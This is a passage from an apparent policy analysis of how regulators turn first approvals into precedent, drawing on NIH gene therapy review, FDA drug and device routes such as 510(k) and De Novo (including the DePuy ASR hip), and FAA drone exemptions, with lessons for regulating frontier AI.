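| Up to 1995 | At first all of them (100 percent in 1992) | Yes |
| 1995 to 1997 | Novel trials | Only if it was novel |
| 1997 to 2016 | Trials that raised new or important issues (37 percent in 2002, 20 percent in 2012) | No |
| 2016 to 2019 | Exceptional cases, of which there were very few | No |
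| Since April 2019 | None | No |

Early decisions let later applicants skip the scrutiny that Anderson and Rosenberg had faced if they used a familiar vector on a familiar disease. Applicants with new methods still had to go through it. Precedent therefore favoured established methods over new ones, but it did not bind newcomers to terms that suited the first applicants.

No general rule replaced individual decisions when NIH withdrew, so the change only loosely resembles the progression from supervision to rules that Schuett and colleagues recommend for AI. The FDA still examined each proposed trial and had 30 days to let it proceed or put it on hold. It reviewed 840 gene therapy applications between 1996 and 2013, according to the Institute of Medicine. NIH could safely step back partly because the FDA, which had legal powers and a growing specialist staff, was still deciding case by case.

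### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had an inherited disorder that kept his liver from clearing ammonia properly. In September 1999 he died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a modified cold virus carrying a working gene. He had been in fairly good health, unlike the dying patients in the first trial.

The committee had approved this trial in December 1995, when NIH could still block it. The New York Times reported after the death that the researchers had agreed during the committee's review to put the virus into the bloodstream instead of directly into the liver. The FDA later told them to return to their original plan, and nobody informed the committee.

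According to the Institute of Medicine, investigators also found that the researchers had conflicts of interest, changed the protocol without approval, left information out of the consent documents and did not report adverse events properly. The FDA had not shared enough information with NIH either. Many researchers running trials elsewhere had sent the required reports of adverse events to the FDA but not to NIH.

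There is little evidence that earlier approvals had made the committee careless. It gave the Pennsylvania trial a full review, and in the same year it unanimously deferred the brain tumour trial. The cutbacks of 1996 and 1997 came too late to affect the approval, though they may have made it harder for the committee to follow the trial afterwards.

However, earlier trials may have made NIH as a whole too confident. When it proposed abolishing the committee in 1996, it argued that the original safety fears had not come true. That conclusion depended on researchers reporting harm. If they were already failing to report to NIH in the early 1990s, the safety record was weaker evidence than it seemed. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it relaxed its reviews after a run of approvals without known incidents, unless it could check that developers were reporting incidents.

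The reforms after Gelsinger's death therefore focused on what happens after approval. From 2001, researchers had to send the same adverse event forms to both agencies, and in 2004 the agencies opened a public database of trials. Committee members with clinical experience began meeting every quarter to look for patterns across trials, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set up an office after Three Mile Island to study malfunctions. NIH also moved the committee's public discussions ahead of reviews by local ethics boards and biosafety committees, so those bodies could use the committee's advice.

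### Duplicate work and public discussion

Companies had long complained about having to satisfy two agencies. In 1996 the president of the Biotechnology Industry Organization supported abolishing the committee because companies had to pass both its review and the FDA's, according to BioWorld. The complaint grew stronger as the FDA gained expertise. By 2013 both were reviewing the safety of the same trials, and the FDA asked for far more detail about animal tests and manufacturing.

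Only the committee reviewed trials in public. Patients, rival researchers and journalists could attend its meetings, and other scientists could learn from a trial's problems before running their own. The FDA and the local bodies met in private, and the law required the FDA to keep confidential much of what companies told it.

It is harder to say how much safer the meetings made the trials. One study of 53 public reviews from December 2000 to June 2004 found that committee members most often raised the choice of patients, particularly the need to exclude those at higher risk. The Institute of Medicine points out that the study did not record how serious the concerns were or check whether other experimental treatments would have raised just as many.

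NIH asked the Institute for advice, and the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) recommended keeping public review for exceptional cases. A trial would qualify if other regulators could not review it adequately and it met at least one of three criteria:

- It was the first use in people of a new vector, genetic material or delivery method.
- Its safety data came from a new laboratory or animal model of unproven value.
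- It might have toxic effects that were not widely known, which would make it hard for other regulators to assess.

The NIH director could also choose trials for review if they raised significant social or ethical concerns. NIH (2016) changed its selection criteria after this advice. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* explains that local boards would decide whether a trial warranted the committee's review.

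Very few trials qualified for review, and *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research*, a 2018 NIH notice, cited this as a reason to end the reviews. That reasoning is weak, because the number of reviews depended on who was allowed to ask for them. One commenter on the proposal suggested that committee members might have picked more trials if given the chance.

The agency received 43 comments, most of which supported some parts of the plan and criticised others. PRIM&R, a research ethics association, accepted that duplicate requirements should go but objected to ending the committee's role. In its final decision, NIH (2019) replied that there was not enough evidence to justify special oversight for gene therapy. It had also argued that a newer public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, now provided some of the transparency the committee once had. But at the committee's meetings, outsiders could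 hear experts question the people running a trial, which they can't do on a website that only describes it.

The reviews ended in April 2019. NIH renamed the committee and told it to discuss new biotechnologies in general instead of individual trials. NIH also stopped updating the database created after Gelsinger's death, because it would no longer receive the reports. Keeping the public discussion without the duplication would have meant opening the FDA's own reviews to the public, and Congress would probably have had to change the confidentiality laws to allow that.

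## Drugs and medical devices: being first and following a precedent

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which still decides on each gene therapy trial, also decides whether companies may sell individual drugs and medical devices. It gained power over new drugs in 1938 and over devices in 1976, and has since handled enough applications for researchers to compare the first company in a market with later ones. The first companies waited longer than their rivals for approval of devices, whereas we would expect the FDA to treat them better if first applicants tend to capture a regulator. They waited slightly less time for approval of drugs, but that advantage could arise without capture.

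### The first device in a category

In *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology* (2014), Ariel Stern studied 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, for which companies sought premarket approval between 1977 and 2007. Premarket approval is the FDA's strictest route for devices and requires evidence that the device is safe and effective. The FDA sorts devices into narrow product codes by design and purpose, and the sample covered 249 of these codes. Stern compared the first applicant in each code with the first company to apply after the FDA had approved the first applicant's device. She adjusted for the year, the medical specialty, the company and its experience with the FDA, and whether the device qualified for faster review.

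The pioneers waited 7.2 months (34 percent) longer. The journal version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), gives the same figures. Stern found no clear delay for the second, third or fourth company in a code, so nearly all the delay fell on whoever went first. She estimated that tying up capital for that long cost at least $6.7 million, about 7 percent of the average cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. In return, a pioneer had the market to itself for 3.8 years on average.

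Stern tested whether first devices are delayed because reviewers need time to understand new technology. She studied heart devices, because the FDA sometimes gives a new product code to a new design of a familiar device. It approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in the mid-1980s, and began giving later designs their own codes in 1997. The first device in a new code took five to seven months longer even when the FDA already knew the technology. Being the first of a whole family, such as the first defibrillator of any kind, made no clear difference once she accounted for the product code. But this part of the study covered fewer than 200 devices, and its margin of error is wide enough that new technology could add a delay of several months.

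Stern thinks the main problem was that neither the companies nor the FDA knew what an application should contain. Companies first applied in 2002 to sell drug-eluting stents, which are mesh tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug. In March 2008, the FDA published guidance on how it would evaluate them. By then, companies had applied to sell five, and the FDA had approved four. Average review times fell after the FDA issued guidance for these stents and for three other groups of heart devices.

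| Device | Average review before guidance | Average review after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | 15.4 months | 8.8 months |
| Other stents for blood vessels | 13.5 months | 8.0 months |
| Heart valves | 11.8 months | 9.0 months |
| Catheters for treating abnormal heart rhythms | 14.3 months | 9.4 months |

Stern compared these devices with similar ones that never got guidance and estimated the time saved at 6.1 months, or 41 percent. However, only 15 applications came after the guidance. The FDA also probably wrote it after learning how to judge these devices, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Stern recommends publishing guidance sooner. NIH did something similar for gene therapy, publishing its questions three years before it received an application.

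Small device companies seem to have avoided going first. Among makers of heart devices, small private firms without a large parent made up 7 to 17 percent of pioneers and 14 to 23 percent of followers, depending on the definition. The difference is statistically weak. But small firms made up a much larger share of pioneers in the drug industry, 36 to 55 percent, according to Stern's work as reported in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*.

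These results count against the idea that the FDA favoured pioneers, at least on speed. They don't show whether the guidance that followed suited the pioneer's product. A company might gladly wait seven months if its rivals then had to meet requirements based on its design.

Rivals can also have an interest in the pioneer's success. Stern studied the votes of 1,545 members of the FDA's outside advisory committees at 110 meetings on new products. Members with recent financial ties to industry were about 18 percent more likely to support a new device, but no more likely to support a new drug. The difference came from members with ties to the applicant's competitors. Stern suggests that they were making it easier for the competitors to get their own devices approved later. She also offers a more innocent explanation, that people who are optimistic about medical technology are more likely both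 to work with industry and to vote yes. If her first explanation is right, the companies that follow the pioneer may be partly responsible for regulatory capture.

### Why the first drug gets through faster

*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues, 2010) found the opposite pattern in drugs. According to Stern's summary, the second drug for a disease spent just over a week longer in review than the first, or about 1.2 percent. In her own analysis of 693 drugs, review time rose by about 2 percent with each successive drug for a disease. If that increase stayed constant, the tenth drug would spend about a fifth longer in review than the first.

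Faster approval for early entrants looks like what capture theory predicts. The economist George Stigler argued that one should infer a regulation's real purpose from who benefits. Carpenter (2004) disputes that inference in *Protection without Capture*, using a mathematical model in which a regulator with no favourites among companies still approves early entrants faster.

In the model, the regulator revises its estimate of a drug's danger as trial results come in. Waiting improves the estimate, but patients who want the drug grow impatient and put pressure on the regulator and on politicians. If an approval turns out badly, the regulator loses its reputation for protecting the public, and a later recall does not restore it. The best policy is to approve the drug once its estimated danger falls below a threshold. The threshold is higher when the political benefit of approval is larger, so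 such drugs are approved sooner.

That benefit depends on how many patients the drug would help who have no treatment yet. Let *L* be the number of people with the disease, *w* the political weight of each, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ the shares of patients that the first and second drugs cure. Leaving aside drugs still in development, the benefit of approving the first drug is *wLg*₁, and the benefit of approving the second is

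*wLg*₂(1 − *g*₁).

In an invented example, a disease affects 100,000 people, the first drug cures 40 percent of them, and each later drug cures 60 percent of those not yet cured.

| Drug | Patients still without a cure | Share the drug cures | Patients newly cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100,000 | 40 percent | 40,000 |
| Second | 60,000 | 60 percent | 36,000 |
| Third | 24,000 | 60 percent | 14,400 |

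The second drug is much better than the first, but the regulator gains less by approving it. It would have to cure more than two-thirds of patients to be approved as quickly as the first. The first company's advantage comes entirely from patients, though the company benefits as much as if it had lobbied for it.

The argument relies on the assumption that patients lose interest in new drugs once they have one that works. Carpenter defends this assumption by noting that there are few documented cases of patients pressing the FDA to approve a cheaper drug for a disease that already had a treatment. The assumption seems less plausible for chronic diseases, where many patients dislike the drug they take.

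In the model, companies that apply often also have an advantage. The regulator learns about a company's general standard of work from each application, so it is less uncertain about the next. A familiar company can therefore get faster approval than an unknown one even if its safety record is somewhat below average. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (2004), Carpenter and colleagues tested this on 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. They concluded that large firms got faster approvals mainly because the FDA knew them better and because they more often entered a market early.

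None of this rules out capture. In Carpenter's model, a company's political influence can multiply the benefit of approval, which increases the early entrant's advantage. The 2010 paper also names capture and pressure from patients as possible causes. So faster approval for the first applicant or a large one is, on its own, weak evidence of capture.

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models companies that know more about their products than the regulator does and decide how much to test before applying. When testing is short, mistaken approvals tend to go to large companies and mistaken refusals to small ones. The pattern reverses when testing is long. A 30-day review of an AI model would presumably count as short.

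### Why drugs and devices may differ

Stern's explanation is that the FDA wants to approve the first product of its kind quickly, for the reasons Carpenter gives, but also has to work out how to judge it, which takes time. This is fairly easy for drugs, because nearly all of them are pills, injections or something similar, and companies normally test them in three phases of trials. It is harder for devices, which range from breast implants to pacemakers and for which the law accepts many kinds of evidence. In 2002, for example, Acorn Cardiovascular thought it was close to approval for a device that shrinks enlarged hearts, but the FDA asked for a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

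The two studies also define "first" differently. A drug is first if no earlier drug treats the same group of diseases, while a device is first if the FDA has given it a new product code. The FDA may create a new code because it already sees something in the design that needs a closer look. Part of the 7.2 months may therefore reflect the FDA's reason for creating the code.

Regulators and developers have no settled format for the evidence on frontier AI, which makes it closer to devices than to drugs on the point that seems to matter most. On Stern's account, the first developer to apply would probably bear the burden of working out that format. Carpenter's familiarity effect would then help the same few companies with each new model.

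### Following an earlier device

Most devices never go through premarket approval. A company whose device resembles one already on the market can use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, which the FDA calls a predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The company can often do this without a clinical trial.

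For years a new kind of device with no predicate counted as high-risk by default, however harmless it was. In 1997 Congress created the De Novo route for such devices when their risk is low or moderate, and in 2012 it made the route easier to use. *Beyond the 510(k)* (Aboy, Crespo and Stern, 2024) describes the route as less burdensome than what inventors of such devices would otherwise have faced. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new category of device and usually attaches requirements called "special controls". Later companies can then use the first device as a predicate, but their devices must meet the same controls.

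| Route | What the applicant has to show | What later applicants inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | The device is safe and effective | The duty to make their own full case |
| De Novo | The risks of a new kind of device are manageable | A predicate and a written set of controls |
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one | One more possible predicate |

In 2018, for example, the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, AI software that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients. The special controls require later products of this kind to have clinical data on their accuracy, tests of whether users can operate them properly, and a training programme for the people who take the photographs. A competitor, EyeArt, got 510(k) clearance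 in 2020.

The first company had to establish what evidence would satisfy the FDA, and EyeArt's maker could then read what was required. The controls still required later companies to run a clinical study. They set no pass mark, so a better product could not make its predecessor's score the minimum for everyone. This is a fairly attractive way to turn one decision into a general requirement, although the controls might not fit a company with a very different method.

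### One chain of clearances: a metal hip

The metal-on-metal hip, in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup, shows what can go wrong when followers inherit only a product. The 1976 law put these implants in the high-risk class, but it let companies keep using the 510(k) route for older high-risk types until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required premarket approval. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for finishing these decisions. In December 2012, 19 types of high-risk device could still reach patients through the 510(k) route, according to a *New England Journal of Medicine* article by Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg, which Shoulder Arthritis' *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2018) quotes at length.

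In March 2004 the manufacturer DePuy applied to sell a hip implant called the ASR. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) lists three sets of predicates: the liners of DePuy's own Pinnacle metal cups, a metal hip from its competitor Wright Medical, and adapter sleeves that the FDA had cleared in 1997. DePuy argued that the ASR was equivalent to these in design, material and intended use. The match was imperfect because the ASR was a one-piece cup with no separate liner. The FDA cleared it in August 2005, after almost 17 months.

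The FDA then cleared a cup called the ASR 300 in January 2008. Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR 300 ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* lists the ASR of 2005 among the cup's predicates, so the new cup was compared with a device that had only a short history itself.

In April 2008 the FDA received DePuy's application for the ASR XL, which added cups of 64 to 70 millimetres to a range that had ended at 62. DePuy named both earlier ASR products among seven predicates and wrote that it was simply adding sizes. It provided no clinical data, according to Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*. The FDA cleared the device on 2 July, after about 12 weeks.

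In September 2008 Australia's registry of joint replacements reported that surgeons had to replace ASR hips unusually often. DePuy withdrew the hip from Australia in 2009, citing falling demand. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 percent of patients had needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy began a worldwide recall that August.

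A five-year failure rate from 2010 must come mostly from patients who had surgery around 2005 or earlier, so the problem was in the original design, well before the larger sizes came out. Surgeons in other countries were already implanting ASR hips when DePuy named the 2005 device as a predicate, but the 510(k) route did not require the company to show how those patients were doing.

Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ASR XL's ancestry back more than five decades through 95 devices, 52 of them cups or other parts of the socket. An FDA clearance in this chain meant only that a device was no worse than its predecessor, yet many of the earlier devices had never had a safety review, and some had gone out of use because they performed badly.

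Small differences can also add up. Suppose each new device could differ from its predicate by up to 5 percent on some measure. After ten generations, a device could differ from the original by 63 percent, although no reviewer had approved a change of more than 5 percent.

The FDA eventually ended the chain by requiring premarket approval for all of these hips. It proposed the requirement in January 2013 and published the final order in February 2016. According to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, companies have not been allowed to sell them without that approval since May 2016. May 2016 was 40 years after Congress classed the hips as high-risk and almost six years after the recall.

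### Recalled predecessors and AI devices

A company may use a recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA has formally removed it from the market or a court has ruled against it. In a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Kushal Kadakia and colleagues examined 156 devices that were cleared through the 510(k) route and had class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious category, for faults likely to cause serious injury or death. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those, or 44 percent, had a predicate with a class I recall of its own.

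They also compared devices whose predicates had such recalls with a matched group whose predicates did not. Devices in the first group were 6.4 times as likely to have a class I recall later. The study does not prove that the new devices inherited specific faults. Some kinds of device, such as ventilators, are dangerous whenever they fail, and many recalls concern manufacturing errors that a successor need not repeat. But a difference that large is a good reason to ask any company that cites a recalled device as a predicate to explain how it fixed the problem.

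The study probably understates the problem in one respect. It would not have counted the ASR XL, one of the best-known failures of the 510(k) route, because the FDA recorded the device's withdrawal as a class II recall (*Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*, 2011).

Many medical AI devices now rely on chains of this kind. By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, most of which had come through the 510(k) route. In a 2023 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Urs Muehlematter, Christian Bluethgen and Kerstin Vokinger traced the predicates of AI-enabled devices that the FDA cleared through that route between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next in a chain.

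A comparison with software that does not learn from data probably cannot reveal the typical faults of software that does, such as poor performance on patients unlike those in its training data. A company can fill this gap by submitting test results for its own product, which the FDA often requests. The researchers found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components. This is mildly reassuring, but the devices were new, and a tumour missed by software may be harder to notice than a failed hip implant.

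### Criticism, defence and reform

The Institute of Medicine reviewed the 510(k) route at the FDA's request and published its report in 2011. It concluded that the route could not show that new devices were safe and effective, because it compared them with older devices, most of which had never had to be shown safe and effective themselves. It found the route too flawed to fix and recommended replacing it with a system that checked devices both before and after they went on sale. The committee did not have the data to tell whether devices already on the market were safe, and it stressed that it was not calling them unsafe.

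Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, replied that the agency did not think the route should be abolished but was open to improving it. The route's defenders could cite a study by Ralph Hall, a law professor, who found that fewer than 0.5 percent of 510(k) submissions had led to a class I recall between 2005 and 2009, though the ASR hip would also count as a success by that measure.

There is better evidence that lighter review can have benefits. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA loosened its requirements for some established types of device. More companies entered the market, and companies produced more and better new technology. Innovation increased most among small and inexperienced firms. Prices fell for the procedures that used the devices. The FDA already had experience with these types of device, so the results do not support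 light review for something new.

Congress also put pressure on the FDA. It summoned Shuren four times in 2011, and members accused the agency of being too slow. Under his leadership, approvals of new devices more than tripled and warnings to manufacturers fell by about 80 percent, according to *U.S. goal to be ‘first’ on devices worries former regulators*, an Associated Press investigation published by WHYY. These figures suggest that a case-by-case regulator can become more lenient without changing its rules, though they do not show that the approvals were wrong. The agency may have become more efficient or found other ways to correct companies.

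The FDA kept the 510(k) route and tightened it in stages. In 2014 it told companies not to take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another. In 2018 it disclosed that almost a fifth of recent clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old. In 2019 it began letting makers of some familiar types of device meet published FDA performance criteria instead of comparing their product directly with an older one. In 2023 it proposed, in nonbinding draft guidance, that companies avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

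Of these reforms, the published performance criteria do the most to stop drift. Every applicant must meet the same fixed requirement, so small changes over successive generations of devices cannot lower it. But the FDA can write such criteria only for devices it understands well, so they cover few device types.

Since 2025 the FDA has found it harder to write general guidance. In April of that year the industry group AdvaMed complained that companies developing medical AI were taking on more risk because the Trump administration had halted new guidance on it, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists. An executive order required agencies to withdraw ten rules or guidance documents for each new one, and the FDA had dismissed staff who worked on guidance. By October the device centre planned at most 21 documents for 2026. FDA Law Blog's *Where Have All the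 Good Guidance Gone?* (2025) warned that companies would need more individual advice before applying.

FDA has since issued guidance on software that helps doctors make decisions and on cybersecurity, listed in *Devices Guidances* with dates in January and February 2026. However, Stowe (2026) noticed in *Regulatory must reads* that the device centre had begun to change policy through a type of guidance that it can issue without asking for comments first. Companies then get an answer sooner, but competitors and patients have no say until the guidance is already in use.

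If Stern is right about guidance, the first companies in a new field will suffer most from a shortage of it. Large companies can also afford more meetings with FDA staff, and what they learn there usually stays private.

A precedent can make approval harder or easier for later applicants, depending largely on what they have to match. The maker of EyeArt had to match written controls, which kept the standard of evidence high but could have shut out a company with an unusual method. DePuy's products were instead compared with earlier ones, and a poor design passed review three times. An AI regulator would be using DePuy's kind of test if it approved each model for being no more dangerous than one already on sale. The severity scale that AI developers drafted in 2026 uses a similar comparison, scoring a bypass by how much it adds to the tools attackers already have.

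## Drone flights approved by exemption before there was a rule

A regulator can let newcomers copy an earlier approval without the drift seen in metal hip implants, if it holds them all to the same written conditions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this with commercial drones from 2014 to 2016, while it was writing a general rule. A few film companies proposed many of the first conditions, and thousands of small businesses were soon flying drones under similar ones. The general rule kept most of the basic flight limits but dropped the requirement for a pilot's licence, which was the condition most likely to keep competitors out.

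### What section 333 allowed

In 2014 US law still banned commercial drone flights unless the FAA gave individual permission. A company needed an exemption from rules written for ordinary aircraft and a separate authorisation to use the airspace, according to the law firm alert *UAS Takes Flight for Film Companies* (2014).

Congress created the exemption route in section 333 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012. It let the secretary of transportation decide whether particular drones could fly safely without an airworthiness certificate, the FAA's usual proof that an aircraft is fit to fly. The secretary had to consider the drone's size, weight, speed and capability, how close it would fly to airports and populated areas, and whether the operator could see it. On a page that is now archived, the FAA described the exemptions as a bridge to the general rule and promised operators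 who took the legal route "a competitive advantage".

Congress thus gave the FAA a standard for its individual decisions. It also required the FAA to replace those decisions with general rules by 30 September 2015, a deadline the FAA missed by eleven months.

### The film companies' terms

On 25 September 2014 the FAA granted exemptions to six film and television companies. General Aviation News (2014) reported that the companies had prepared their requests jointly, with help from the Motion Picture Association of America. The Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces FAA Exemptions for Commercial UAS* (2014) notes that a seventh company in the group, Flying-Cam, still had to supply more information.

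Only Astraeus Aerial's exemption came with a full analysis. The other five companies received "summary grants", so the FAA was reusing its first decision on the same day it announced that decision.

The FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2014) to Astraeus lists 35 conditions. Astraeus proposed the first 20, though the FAA may have reworded some for clarity. These included a 400-foot ceiling, a second person to watch the drone, a licensed pilot with at least 25 hours of drone experience, and a 500-foot gap between the filming area and anyone not involved. The FAA added the other 15, including requirements to register the drone, warn other pilots before flights, send the local FAA office a plan three days before filming, and report accidents within 24 hours.

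Astraeus asked to fly at night, arguing that film lights would make this safe. The FAA refused because the company had not shown that its crew could keep the drone in sight and avoid obstacles and other aircraft.

The FAA accepted Astraeus's proposal to use pilots with a private licence, which is easier to get than the commercial licence that existing rules required of anyone flying for pay. The Air Line Pilots Association had wanted the FAA to insist on a commercial licence. The FAA compared the syllabuses for the two licences and found that they covered the same basic principles. It concluded that, on a closed film set, experience with drones mattered more than a commercial licence.

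Eighty-six outsiders commented on the application. One objected that meaningful review was impossible because the company's operating manuals were confidential. The FAA replied that it routinely considered confidential material. Its head, Michael Huerta, called the applicants' manuals "a key factor" in the approvals. Because these manuals could be kept confidential, later applicants could read the conditions but not all the evidence behind them.

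The first applicants had supplied more than half of the conditions, which may be a sign of regulatory capture. The FAA's refusal, the conditions it added, and what happened to later applicants are evidence against capture.

### Approval by resemblance

Initially, the FAA took almost as long to approve later applications as it had the first ones. The electric utility Southern Company applied in October 2014 to use drones to find damaged power lines after storms. It waited 163 days, judging by the dates in the FAA's answers to the Senate Commerce Committee. Some applicants waited up to 215 days, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016).

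In April 2015 the FAA began using summary grants for most applications. Contractors used a checklist to see whether an application was complete. If the proposed flights closely resembled ones the FAA had already allowed, the applicant got a standard approval after FAA staff did a final review. In one such approval, the FAA wrote that it had granted exemptions to four companies, including Astraeus, in circumstances "similar in all material respects". Most requests involved filming or collecting data from the air, GPS World reported, and the FAA still published unusual ones for comment and analysed them in detail.

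Gettinger and Holland Michel (2016), in *Analysis of U.S. Drone Exemptions 2014-2015*, counted 30 exemptions in March 2015 and 178 in April. The table combines their figures with the inspector general's total of more than 5,500 by the summer of 2016.

| Year | Exemptions | Waiting times |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, from September | Fewer than ten a month | 121 days for Astraeus |
| 2015 | About 2,700 | Up to 214 days in March, but 71 on average for grants in May |
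| 2016, to the summer | About 2,800 | 191 days on average in one small sample from February |

The waiting times for 2015 come from *FAA Granting Section 333 Exemptions at Increasing Rate* (2015), a post on the industry blog Drone View. The 2016 figure is weaker evidence because it comes from one forum user's sample of 50 grants, posted in *USA §333 Process*. But it fits the inspector general's finding that a surge of applications had recently made the FAA miss its 120-day target again.

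Copying earlier applications opened the market to firms that could hardly have prepared a case like Astraeus' themselves. About 90 percent of the nearly 3,000 companies with exemptions had fewer than ten employees and less than $1 million in annual revenue, according to an industry association's analysis reported by Precision Farming Dealer. Gettinger and Holland Michel noticed that many companies planning several kinds of work seemed to have pasted their descriptions of that work from earlier applications.

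The first applicants' equipment did not become the standard either. Astraeus needed new permission to fly anything other than its own eight-rotor design. A later FAA exemption let its holder fly any drone under 55 pounds on a list of models already approved for someone else. By the end of 2015, two-thirds of the drones named in exemptions came from the Chinese manufacturer DJI.

By then the FAA had something close to a general rule, except that each company had to apply to be covered. Copying reduced the work in each decision, but the FAA still had to process thousands of them. The industry association argued that exemptions were no substitute for finished rules, even though some of its members were receiving exemptions.

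### Which terms survived in the 2016 rule

The general rule for small drones, known as Part 107, took effect on 29 August 2016. The table compares its main terms, from the FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), with the conditions for Astraeus.

| Subject | Astraeus exemption, 2014 | Who proposed it | Part 107, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Under 55 pounds | Astraeus | Same |
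| Altitude | Up to 400 feet | Astraeus | Same, or within 400 feet of a taller structure |
| Line of sight | Pilot must always be able to see the drone | Astraeus | Nearly the same |
| Observer | Required | Astraeus | Optional |
| Pilot | Private pilot's licence, medical certificate and drone experience | Astraeus | Knowledge test and security check, or an existing licence with online training |
| Speed | Up to 50 knots | Astraeus | Up to 87 knots |
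| Uninvolved people | At least 500 feet away, or 200 with approval | Astraeus | No flying over them in the open |
| Night | Banned | FAA | Banned, except at twilight with lights |
| Visibility | At least 3 miles | FAA | Same |
| Other aircraft | Drone gives way | FAA | Same |
| Flying from a moving vehicle | Banned | FAA | Allowed in sparsely populated areas |
| Airspace permission | Always required | FAA | Required only in controlled airspace |

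A law firm wrote in a JD Supra summary (2016) that Part 107 "largely tracks" the exemption terms, while FAA officials told the inspector general that the rule was generally more permissive. Both descriptions are fair, because the FAA kept the basic limits on flight but relaxed most of the conditions that made flying expensive.

The pilot's licence requirement is the most relevant to the worry about binding precedent. Astraeus had pointed out that few licensed pilots knew how to fly this kind of drone. If the FAA had kept the requirement, companies that already employed such pilots would have had an advantage over others. Instead, the FAA began accepting cheaper sport and recreational licences in April 2015, and under Part 107 a newcomer could qualify for about $150.

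The terms that survived are not evidence that the rule was based on Astraeus' exemption, because the 55-pound limit comes from Congress' definition of a small drone, and the FAA had recommended a 400-foot ceiling for model aircraft since 1981. The FAA also updated the exemptions. When one early holder asked for an amendment, the FAA replaced that holder's conditions with those it had since written for the drone maker Aeryon Labs. Companies with exemptions could keep flying under them after 2016 or switch to the new rule, according to Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Issues Major New Rules Permitting Commercial Use of Drones*.

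### How much the FAA learned

The FAA wrote that Part 107 drew on public comments and its experience with exemptions, but that experience can explain only part of the rule. The FAA's February 2015 proposal already replaced the pilot's licence with a knowledge test, and the agency had granted a few dozen exemptions at most by then. The thousands of approvals that followed came too late to have prompted that choice, though they could have confirmed it.

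The FAA also neglected much of the evidence that exempted flights produced. Companies had to report their flights monthly, but the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that nobody routinely analysed the reports. One operator's reports showed for four months that it was flying at night, in breach of its exemption, but an inspector discovered this only when he requested the reports after a complaint. The FAA did not check whether operators met their conditions or understood them. It often did not know where they flew, because many had applied through lawyers and the file contained only the lawyer's address.

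Reports of drone sightings, mostly from pilots, rose from 238 in 2014 to more than 1,100 in 2015. These reports are weak evidence of whether the exemptions were safe, because the FAA had not verified the sightings and many of the drones probably belonged to people without permission. Years later, *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the FAA still lacked reliable information about how often people flew small drones unsafely.

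An agency can therefore make thousands of decisions and learn mainly how to process applications. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, the FAA had results almost immediately, but it did not set up a system for learning from them.

### Flights beyond the operator's sight

Part 107 kept the ban on flying beyond the operator's sight but let the FAA waive it and several other limits for applicants who could show that their flights would be safe. By spring 2017 the FAA had received more than 1,000 applications for waivers of all kinds and granted more than 300, according to TV Technology's *IG Audits FAA Over Drone Waiver Process*. Rupprecht Law explains that the old exemption route is still available under section 44807, mainly for heavier drones, though it can also cover flights beyond the operator's sight.

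The FAA took much longer to move from individual decisions to a rule here. It proposed Part 108 on 7 August 2025, almost nine years after Part 107 took effect. A 2024 law required it to issue the final rule by 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December that the rule had been under White House review since July and was still not final.

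Someone watching a drone can steer it away from other aircraft, but a drone flying out of sight needs another way to avoid collisions. The proposal would partly reverse the 2014 condition that drones always give way, by requiring crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some areas. The FAA reopened public comments on this in January 2026, and a later report by Congress's auditors found gaps in the agency's plans for avoiding collisions.

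A general rule could shift some of the burden from drone companies to private pilots, who would have to buy equipment or give way to drones. Rulemaking lets those pilots object before the change takes effect, which they could not easily do if the FAA made it through a series of waivers. It won't be clear whose terms the FAA has accepted until it publishes the final rule.

### Differences from frontier AI

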